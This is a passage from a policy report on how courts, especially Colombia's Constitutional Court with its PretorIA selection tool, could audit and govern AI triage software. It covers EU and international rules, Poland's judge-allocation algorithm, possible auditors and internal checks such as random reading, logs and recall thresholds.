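These results don't match the danger to claimants very well. The labeller is treated more lightly, although a missing label can hide case 9 just as a low rank can. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider specifies. If interns stop reading unlabelled rulings, the labeller becomes a filter, but its documented purpose doesn't change, so the provider may see no reason to reassess it.

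The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Courts probably count as public authorities, so a court that starts using a ranker in 2027 could have until August 2030.

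### What could a European regulator inspect?

Each EU country needs a market surveillance authority to enforce the Act. For AI used in justice, this must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions EU law sets for supervisors of police data protection. A data protection authority could therefore supervise the AI that helps with a court's judicial work, even though it is not allowed to supervise how the court handles personal data in that work.

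The European Commission's *Article 74* page states that market surveillance "shall in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with their judicial activities. The Court of Justice has stronger protection because the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions' AI, is not its market surveillance authority when the Court acts in its judicial capacity.

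The difference in wording suggests that a national authority may examine a national court's tool as long as it doesn't interfere with the court's work, which is close to the proposed compromise. But it is unclear whether judges will accept this reading, because C-245/20 defined judicial capacity so broadly that a court could argue any serious inspection interferes.

The provider of a high-risk tool must give the authority full access to the tool's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as the authority's task requires. The authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to check whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and has been unable to settle that question with tests based on the documentation and data.

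These records could show, for example, that the developers tested a ranker on very few prisoners' claims, but not how many such claims it missed last month. To count those, the authority would need the files that the court received and passed over. Those files belong to the court, and a request for them is more likely to draw the objection that the authority is interfering. The data access that Article 74 describes therefore doesn't by itself allow the test that would find case 9.

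The authority would have even less information about an exempt labeller. It could look up the registration and ask for the provider's documented reasons for claiming the exemption. The 2026 regulation kept the duty to register but reduced the information required.

The same regulation lets public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination bodies, request documents from the market surveillance authority if they need them to do their job. If necessary, the authority must obtain the documents from the provider or from the organisation that uses the system. A body that suspected that a tool was overlooking disabled claimants could request documents this way, within the limits of its jurisdiction.

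### What UNESCO and the Council of Europe ask for

UNESCO's guidelines on AI for courts and tribunals, launched in December 2025, favour outside audits more clearly than the AI Act does. According to Odisha Plus' *UNESCO global AI guidelines for judicial systems* (2025), external experts should be able to examine a system's code, training data and outputs. Under the guidelines, courts should also tell the public when and how they use AI, and shouldn't use a tool for substantive decisions if a judge can't understand and explain how it reached its recommendation.

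To find rulings like case 9, the experts would also need the files that a selection tool left off its shortlists.

The UNESCO guidelines are not binding. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) describes their 15 principles as a benchmark for national and regional standards. A court can make them binding by adopting its own rules. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports that the country's Supreme Court has adopted a regulation in line with the guidelines. The regulation limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, but it is unclear whether it provides for outside audits.

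Self-imposed rules of this kind avoid interference by the executive. But a court can usually change its own rules, and there may be nobody above it to enforce them.

In a 2024 UNESCO survey of people in the justice system, which HackerNoon cites, 73 per cent of respondents considered mandatory regulations and guidelines on AI in the judiciary necessary. While 44 per cent had used AI tools in their work, only 9 per cent had received any training or information about AI. Courts with so little training would find it hard to audit their own software.

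The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike UNESCO's guidelines, a treaty can bind a state, but only once it is in force and the state has ratified it. According to HackerNoon's summary, Article 5 requires states to prevent uses of AI that would weaken democratic institutions. It covers the independence of judges and people's access to justice.

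Judicial independence and access to justice can conflict when a court uses a selection tool. An auditor controlled by the government could threaten the court's independence, while an unaudited tool could reduce access to justice for people whose claims it misses. Article 5 sets both aims but doesn't name an auditor, so a state has to find an arrangement that serves both.

### Poland's random assignment of judges

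Outsiders have already tried to inspect the software that courts use to assign cases to judges. This software affects which judge hears a case, not whether the court hears it. Random assignment prevents anyone from steering a politically sensitive trial towards a friendly judge.

Poland's justice ministry tried out its System of Random Allocation of Cases in three cities in 2017 and introduced it the following year, according to the Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms. Some judges claimed they received more than their share of cases. The ministry published documents explaining the system but withheld the source code. *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*, by Citizens Network Watchdog Poland, reports that when a civil society group asked for the code, the ministry replied that it wasn't public information.

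Another organisation, the Moje Państwo Foundation, went to court. Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland* records a grant of €2,889 for the litigation and notes that a Polish court had ruled against disclosure under freedom of information law. The fund now lists the case as won. It is unclear exactly what the ministry then released, and no published audit establishes whether the draw was fair or manipulated. The Eticas Foundation found no quantitative investigation.

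Winning access to the code would not have been enough to verify the draws. Jan Żankowski, an engineer who advised the Moje Państwo Foundation, explained that the ministry's computer might run a subtly different version from the published one, and that somebody could repeat the draw until it produced the judge they wanted. He wanted the ministry to publish the inputs too, such as the list of judges and the coefficient that sets each one's share of cases. He also wanted the randomness to come from a source that officials couldn't control, such as the day's lottery numbers or share prices. Anyone could then rerun the draw and check the result.

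Suppose ten judges with equal shares receive 1,000 cases by independent random draws, an average of 100 each. One judge complains that she received 120. The chance that at least one of the ten would get 120 or more is about one in five, so her complaint proves little. If she had received 140, the chance of any judge getting that many would be below one in 1,000, and an auditor should suspect a fault. But that suspicion would be wrong if she had a larger coefficient than her colleagues, and outsiders can't rule this out without the inputs.

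Counting cases also can't reveal one rigged draw. If an official redrew a corruption trial until it reached a sympathetic judge, that judge's case count would rise by only one. To detect this, the auditor would need a tamper-proof log of every draw. Selection tools carry a similar risk, because staff could repeat a search with different labels until an inconvenient ruling dropped out of the results. An auditor of PretorIA would therefore need a record of the searches as well as the code.

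On 30 September 2025, Poland's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, decided to let the heads of courts choose two of the three judges who sit on a case. His stated aim was greater effectiveness. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025), a critical account, says the ministry selects these court heads. The change shows that a government can replace a tool instead of repairing it, and that people may be easier to influence than a properly audited draw.

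In Poland, the ministry ran the software and outsiders tried to check the ministry. Opening the records would have protected judges from the executive. Judicial independence is therefore a poor reason to refuse an audit when a government controls the tool, though a much better one when judges control it and a government wants to inspect it.

### Who could do the audit?

The possible auditors have different strengths. The table describes what is typical, but national laws vary a great deal.

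| Auditor | Independence | Access | Skill | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial council | Usually at some distance from ministers, but may be close to the courts | Good in lower courts; a top court may refuse | Knows court procedure; may lack statisticians | Can often set rules for lower courts |
| Public audit office | Usually reports to parliament | Strong for spending; doubtful for case files | Experienced in sampling; needs lawyers to read rulings | Publishes findings and recommendations |
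| Data protection body | Independent by law in the EU | Excluded from courts' judicial data processing there; some access to high-risk AI | Understands data and software | Can enforce the law, but not over judicial work |
| Ombudsman | Usually independent of ministers and courts | Receives complaints; may have to request other records | Knows claimants' problems; may lack technical staff | Usually recommends; Colombia's can also submit insistences |
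| University or civil society researchers | Depends on who pays them and who built the tool | What the court or information law allows | Can combine legal and statistical expertise | Publicity and litigation |

A judicial council is the easiest auditor to reconcile with the European rules, since recital 20 of the GDPR provides for supervision within the judicial system. It can also obtain confidential files most easily. But it may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues, and it may have no authority over the most important court. Brazil's council, for example, has none over the Supreme Court.

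A public audit office would be less likely to protect judges. It could determine whether the software was worth its cost, but it would have to check how well the software works, because a cheap tool that missed half the deserving cases would look like good value on the invoices alone. The office would need to hire people qualified to read the cases, and the court might object that spending auditors had started to judge its docket.

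The ombudsman hears from people whose cases the tool misses, and an auditor could use their complaints to decide where to look. But in Colombia he also submits insistences, which ask the Court to take particular cases. If his staff counted the tool's misses, they might be too ready to count as misses the cases they wanted the Court to take. He would be more useful as a source of leads for a separate auditor.

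Researchers are probably best at measurement. They could design the sample and recruit readers with varied experience, including lawyers who represent prisoners. But researchers shouldn't audit a tool they built, so an outside audit of PretorIA couldn't come from Universidad del Rosario, which managed its development. Researchers also have the weakest right to the files. Without a formal agreement, they might spend years in litigation, as the Polish groups did, and get the code but not the records showing how officials used it.

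Splitting the work between two bodies would partly offset these weaknesses. A judicial body outside the audited court could hold the right of access and keep the files confidential, while independent researchers drew the sample, compared the readers' answers with the tool's and published the totals. Neither body could order the court to select a case. The judicial body could stop the researchers from publishing names or deliberations, but it shouldn't be able to block a low recall figure.

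This is harder at a country's highest court, where there may be no judicial body with authority over it. Unless the law provides for an audit, which Colombian law does not clearly do, the court would have to invite the researchers itself. Nobody could then call the audit interference, but the court could end it after a bad first report. To be of much use, the invitation would have to cover several audits and commit the court, before seeing the results, to publishing them.

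## What internal procedures would prevent unchecked selection?

Outside audits happen only occasionally, and a country's highest court can usually refuse them. Most of the time, people like the prisoner in case 9, whose dialysis claim looked like a dispute over vans, depend on the court's own procedures for catching mistakes.

Guidance from two organisations helps here. The Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) publishes the *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023, revised June 2025), a 29-question questionnaire for court managers who want to buy, build or update AI software, including software that prioritises cases. Some answers trigger a warning to reconsider deploying the system. *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), from the US National Center for State Courts, is a longer guide, with topics ranging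 from choosing a first project to negotiating contracts.

The procedure below draws on both but goes further, because the CEPEJ questionnaire includes no minimum accuracy, no random reading of excluded files and no threshold for switching a tool off. No court appears to have tested the whole procedure on a selection tool. Some evidence, mostly from related work, supports random reading, blind relabelling, trial runs and a separate route to selection. Logs and change control are common practice, but it is unclear how many errors they prevent. The other steps are based on reasoning alone.

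### Dividing the work

The people who write the classification rules shouldn't test them, because they have an interest in a good result. Saavedra and Upegui describe several offices at Colombia's Constitutional Court that could share the work. Their account is based on the 2015 rules, which the Court appears to have replaced in 2025.

| Office | Job in this procedure | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
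| Technical team and Systems Area | Maintain the rules and the log | Choose or judge the test rulings |
| Analysis unit | Uses the tool, reports errors, proposes changes | Test its own preselection |
| Secretary General | Draws random samples, controls access to the log, suspends labels | Edit the rules |
| Rapporteur's office, which catalogues the Court's decisions | Runs the tests | Edit the rules or preselect cases |
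| Full court | Approves uses, minimum recall and new labels; lifts suspensions | Change a minimum after seeing a bad result |

Interns in the judges' offices work on preselection all year, even when their own judge isn't selecting. So the Rapporteur's office would need to test files with readers who hadn't already handled them.

This division is only partly independent, because every office answers to the same judges. In the UK, the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) addresses audit and risk assurance committees, which oversee projects rather than run them. The National Center for State Courts recommends a governance committee that includes outside legal experts, ethicists and community representatives as well as court staff. The court would find it harder to hide a bad test result if an outside member received every result at the same time as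 the judges.

The CEPEJ questionnaire is weaker on this point. The manager ticks a box to show who checked the system for bias, such as the court's IT department, the supplier or an independent auditor, but no answer leads to any further step.

### Before use

| Step | Failure it prevents | Responsible | Record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the purpose and forbidden uses | A search turns into a filter | Analysis unit | Statement of a page or two | A few days |
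| Approve the statement | Technical staff settle legal questions | Full court | Minutes and a published agreement | One item at a meeting |
| Run a trial beside the existing process | The court adopts a tool because it is fast | Secretary General | Both lists of cases and the readers' verdicts | About 520 hours |
| Set and test a minimum recall for each label | Staff rely on a label that misses too much | Full court sets it; Rapporteur's office tests | Result for each label | About 467 hours |

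PretorIA's stated purpose might be "to help staff find and count rulings by subject". Forbidden uses could include predicting outcomes, scoring claimants, ranking files and excluding a ruling that nobody has read. The last ban is the most important, because staff can break it without changing the software.

Under CEPEJ's questionnaire, a court that can't clearly define the problem, or the context in which it will use the tool, should reconsider deploying it. The National Center for State Courts advises courts to identify a need before looking for technology. Colombia's Court had a backlog, but it tried Prometea after a chance meeting at a conference, without first looking at other options.

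**Approval.** The 2015 rules already require the full court to approve a new methodology before the analysis unit changes its guidelines for case summaries. A tool that affects which rulings staff read should get at least as much scrutiny. The full court approved a phase of PretorIA's development in July 2020, but that is different from approving a list of permitted uses.

In a month-long trial, two interns could preselect cases with PretorIA while everyone else works without it. Readers who don't know which group chose each file would then examine the files that only one group put forward. The interns would spend about 320 hours on the trial. If the groups disagree about 600 files, reading each one twice, at ten minutes per reading, would add 200 hours.

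Texas courts gradually introduced software that checks whether electronic filings meet minimum standards, according to the National Center for State Courts. They began with one type of case, and at first the software was right about 60 per cent of the time. Staff reviewed its decisions and gave feedback, and the courts' director of information services now says it is more accurate than people. He gives no figures for that comparison, and staff who saw the software's decision first may have been inclined to agree with it. Checking a filing against fixed standards is also much easier than recognising a new legal question.

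The court should choose its measures of success before the tool's trial. The US guide's examples include processing 300 filings a day and cutting a weekly task from eight hours to two. It also mentions precision and recall. A court that measured only speed could call the trial a success even if the tool missed case 9.

The full court should set the tool's minimum recall, because this figure determines how many claimants the tool may miss. The court might require 90 per cent for labels that staff use to find urgent claims and accept less for labels used only in statistics.

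A test needs about 1,400 random rulings if one in ten should have the label (see the chapter on auditing). At an assumed ten minutes each, one reader would need about 233 hours, or nearly six 40-hour weeks, and two independent readers would need 467 hours in total. Ten minutes may be optimistic, since the research assistants who labelled cases for Worledge and colleagues averaged 14.1 minutes per case. At that speed, one reader would need 329 hours.

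Testers can use the same readings to check every common label at once, but the readings will contain too few examples of a rare label to test it. Staff shouldn't use a rare label to narrow a search until the testers have collected more examples of it.

### During use

| Step | Failure it prevents | Responsible | Record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a route that doesn't depend on the tool | A missing label ends a claimant's chances | Secretary General | Register of petitions and insistences | Small, because the routes exist |
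| Read 300 random files a month without the output | Misses stay hidden | Secretary General draws the files; Rapporteur's office arranges the reading | Readers' verdicts | 50 hours a month |
| Log the version, labels, rank and searches | Nobody can establish why a file went unread | Systems Area | Entry for every file | Set-up and storage |
| Record reasons for overrides | The court can't distinguish corrections from mistakes | Analysis unit | A code and a few words | About 8 hours a month for 2,000 decisions |

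In Colombia, petitions, insistences and a selecting judge's own preselection can all bring a case forward regardless of how PretorIA labels it. Insistences recovered hundreds of cases between 2002 and 2006, which is good evidence for keeping these routes. Staff should read a petition and the ruling before they look at PretorIA's output. Lower courts could also explain the petition procedure at the end of every tutela ruling, so that people who don't know about it, such as prisoners, can use it.

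CEPEJ includes a question about whether people have a human alternative to the AI system, but that question doesn't apply to triage software. This gap is serious because people whose cases the software overlooks may need that alternative most.

**Random reading.** The Secretary General numbers every file on arrival, so his office can draw a random sample by number before anyone sees the labels. The readers should finish while the Court can still select the cases, and they should send any file they think deserves attention to the selecting judges in the usual way. The Court will also have people who can still preselect cases if it has to switch the tool off.

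**Logs.** The entry for case 9 might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule version | 14 |
| Quality of extracted text | Good |
| Labels | Prison; transport |
| Searches that returned the file | 0 of 212 |
| Highest position in a list | None |
| Opened by | Nobody |
| Outcome | Excluded |

Each month, the Secretary General could use the log to count the excluded files that nobody had opened. If the Court forbids staff to exclude unread rulings, the count should be zero. A count in the thousands would mean that staff were using the search to exclude files as well as to find them.

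The office could also compare the number of files received each day with the number PretorIA processed. That would settle whether the tool skips any files, which the published totals are too rough to show.

The software should record times automatically. At the Zacatecas prosecutors' office, Sobrino and colleagues found that staff sometimes entered updates in batches, so some recorded times were off by up to a week.

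*Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* (Quiniou, 2025) describes GIADA 2, an Italian system that assigns criminal cases automatically and keeps a similar log of every login, consultation and change to the data. The court's own team and third parties audited the system and found no bias. GIADA 2 shows that a court can keep such a log, but the account is a self-assessment and includes no error rate.

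Quiniou, who helped write the CEPEJ questionnaire, reports that courts and ministries tested it on four systems in 2024. He classes all four as limited-risk, including GIADA 2, which he puts in that category because it performs triage. That classification may be fair for software that assigns cases to judges, but it would be a poor assumption for software that affects whether a judge ever sees a case.

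Interns could choose a reason, such as "missing label", "urgent" or "new question", whenever they override PretorIA's search by putting forward a ruling it didn't return or rejecting one it did. If "missing label" often appeared beside prisoners' claims, the technical team would know to check how PretorIA labels those claims. These reasons concern preselection, so the selecting judges would keep their right to choose without giving grounds.

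### Over time

| Step | Failure it prevents | Responsible | Record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a new sample every year | Old test results hide new errors | Rapporteur's office | Every reader's answers | About 525 hours |
| Approve each rule change | A repair breaks something else, or someone hides cases | Rapporteur's office and analysis unit; full court for major changes | Version history | About 17 hours a change |
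| Investigate error reports | The same fault affects the next claimant | Rapporteur's office | Register of errors and repairs | About 40 hours a year, plus staff reports |
| Suspend a failing label or the tool | Staff keep using something the court knows is faulty | Secretary General | Dated notice | Extra reading while it lasts |
| Publish results | People rely on old or borrowed figures | Press Office | Annual report | A few days |

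**Relabelling.** The sample relabelled each year should consist of recent rulings that the technical team hasn't used to write rules. If the selection criteria change, or lower courts change how they write or send their rulings, the affected labels should be tested before the next annual test.

Worledge and colleagues provide a good model for the work. Their legal experts and court staff revised the labelling instructions several times. Three people then labelled each case independently, and the team used the majority answer. On five of the seven legal requirements, annotators agreed between 88 and 97 per cent of the time; on the other two, they found no defects. The team did not use the court's past decisions as the right answers, because overworked staff had made them. Colombia's Court could use two readers and call on a third when they disagree. If they disagree about something in a quarter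 of the 1,400 rulings, the third reader would add about 58 hours of work.

**Rule changes.** Suppose the technical team wants to add *had no* to the invented rule for "treatment refused", to catch the sentence about the prison having no van. The team runs the old and new versions on last month's rulings and lists every ruling that would gain or lose the label. If 400 would gain it, testers read 100 of them, which takes about 17 hours. If 70 of those say only that the patient had no complaints, the team must narrow the rule and try again.

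The testers and the analysis unit's coordinator could approve ordinary corrections together. The full court should approve adding or removing labels and any change of method, such as a move from hand-written rules to machine learning. Nobody should be able to put their own change into use, and the Court should keep every old version so that an auditor can rerun it.

If the Court bought a model from a supplier, the supplier might change it without the Court knowing. The National Center for State Courts recommends contracts that require advance notice of such changes and let the court test them. Courts should also keep the right to refuse an update that nobody has properly evaluated.

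**Error reports.** At the Superior Court of Orange County, California, staff can rate an internal chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down. Experts monitor the ratings and update the chatbot's source material. This works for answers that staff can see, but they can't flag a ruling that a tool left out.

Colombia's Court should treat every case it selects after an insistence as a possible error by the AI tool. Testers would check the case's labels and whether any search had returned it. The Court selected about 160 such cases a year in 2002–2006. Checking that many at 15 minutes each would take 40 hours a year. If a missing label caused the error, the testers should look for similar rulings immediately, while a judge of the Court can still insist on them.

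**Suspension.** A court should decide when to suspend a label before it sees the results. Suppose the minimum recall is 90 per cent and the sample contains 138 true examples:

| Examples PretorIA finds | Measured recall | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 132 or more | At least 96% | Staff may search by the label |
| 117 to 131 | 85–95% | Staff may not rely on the label alone; testers collect more examples |
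| 116 or fewer | 84% or less | The Secretary General suspends the label |

The suspension line is below 90 per cent to allow for chance. A label with a true recall of exactly 90 per cent would score below 90 in about half of all tests, but it would find 116 or fewer examples only about once in 50 tests. However, a label with a true recall of 85 per cent would not be suspended more than half the time, so staff shouldn't rely on labels in the middle band. A larger sample would narrow that band.

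The Court also needs a way to detect sudden faults between annual tests. If health still accounts for about a quarter of tutelas, PretorIA should label about 1,235 of 5,000 rulings a day as health cases. Chance alone would usually change that number by no more than about 60. The mix of cases also varies, but a fall to 600 would almost certainly indicate a fault.

For the tool as a whole, the trigger could be two confirmed misses in one monthly sample of 300. This would catch only serious failures, because the same rate across 98,000 excluded files would mean about 650 misses.

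Only the full court should be able to lift a suspension. The Secretary General should also use the log to find recent exclusions that the fault may have affected. Suspension is practical only if staff can manage without the tool. Staff at Colombia's Court probably could if they still review each case individually.

A published annual report could give the recall of each label with its margin of error, the number of files excluded without being opened, and the reason for each suspension. People could then quote PretorIA's own results instead of the 96 per cent figure, which belongs to Prometea.

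### Would the checks use up the time saved?

The regular checks would take a little under 1,500 hours a year:

| Check | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 1,400 rulings, two readers, a third for 350 of them | 525 |
| Random reading | 300 files a month at ten minutes | 600 |
| Reasons for overrides | 2,000 a month at 15 seconds | 100 |
| Rule changes | 12 a year, with 100 rulings read for each | 200 |
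| Cases selected after an insistence | 160 at 15 minutes | 40 |
| **Total** | | **1,465** |

This is about 37 weeks' work for one person, not counting the first trial, the engineers' time or any extra reading during a suspension. The Court now appears to receive roughly 1.3 million files a year, so the work comes to four seconds a file, or less than six seconds if each reading took 14.1 minutes. A tool that saved less than six seconds a ruling would hardly be worth having, though no measured time saving has been established for PretorIA.

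The objection is much stronger for a small court, because the samples don't shrink in proportion to the docket. A court with 5,000 files a year could read every one in about 833 hours, which is less time than the checks would take. It would do better without a selection tool, unless it could share the testing with other courts that use the same software.

Courts may also be tempted to cut back on checks once a tool seems reliable. In Texas, staff spent less time reviewing the filing software as it improved. That is reasonable for electronic filing, because lawyers are likely to complain if the software wrongly rejects their filings. A claimant whose tutela goes unread usually doesn't know, so the monthly random reading should continue even if the results look good.

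### Could litigants exploit published rules?

If the Court published PretorIA's patterns, lawyers could fill their claims with words that trigger the labels for urgent cases. PretorIA reads the lower court's ruling and not the claim, but judges often repeat a claimant's account of the facts, so some of those words would end up in the ruling, and claimants with lawyers would benefit most.

The immediate harm would be lower precision. Staff would open more files that didn't belong on their list, and might have less time for the rest. A false label wouldn't get a case selected, because two judges still have to choose it. The Court's selection criteria are already public, so a good lawyer can frame a claim to fit them without seeing any code.

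Some of this adaptation would be welcome. A lawyer who learns to write "the prison refused him medical treatment" rather than "no van was free" makes the claim clearer to people as well as to software.

The Court could publish each label's definition and test results immediately, and release the exact patterns six months after replacing them. An outside auditor could see the current patterns in confidence. This would fall short of the Court's 2020 promise to publish the code, but would be compatible with CEPEJ's questionnaire, which covers whether somebody can audit the source code rather than whether it is public. But a patients' association would have to wait before it could test the rules on its members' rulings. Hiding a gap in a label used only for statistics has little benefit, so the Court may as well publish that label's patterns immediately.

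### Would logs expose the judges' deliberations?

Confidentiality is a more serious concern. The 2015 rules make the selection chamber's meetings and acts confidential, and a record showing that one judge searched repeatedly for rulings about a particular company could reveal what she was thinking.

The Court could keep two logs. The first would record what the software did to each file, including the version, the labels and any rank. It would contain nothing about the judges, so testers and auditors could use it freely. The second would record which staff searched for or opened a file, using codes instead of names. The Court could omit the two selecting judges' searches from this log. An auditor would lose some information, but most of the risk to case 9 comes earlier, when interns decide which rulings to read.

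Orange County restricts access to its chatbot's interaction logs by role, for example to supervisors and managers. Colombia's Court should be stricter and keep the staff log away from the interns' supervisors. If supervisors used the log to measure how fast interns worked, interns would have a reason to open files without reading them. The number of unopened files might then fall to zero even though nobody had read case 9.
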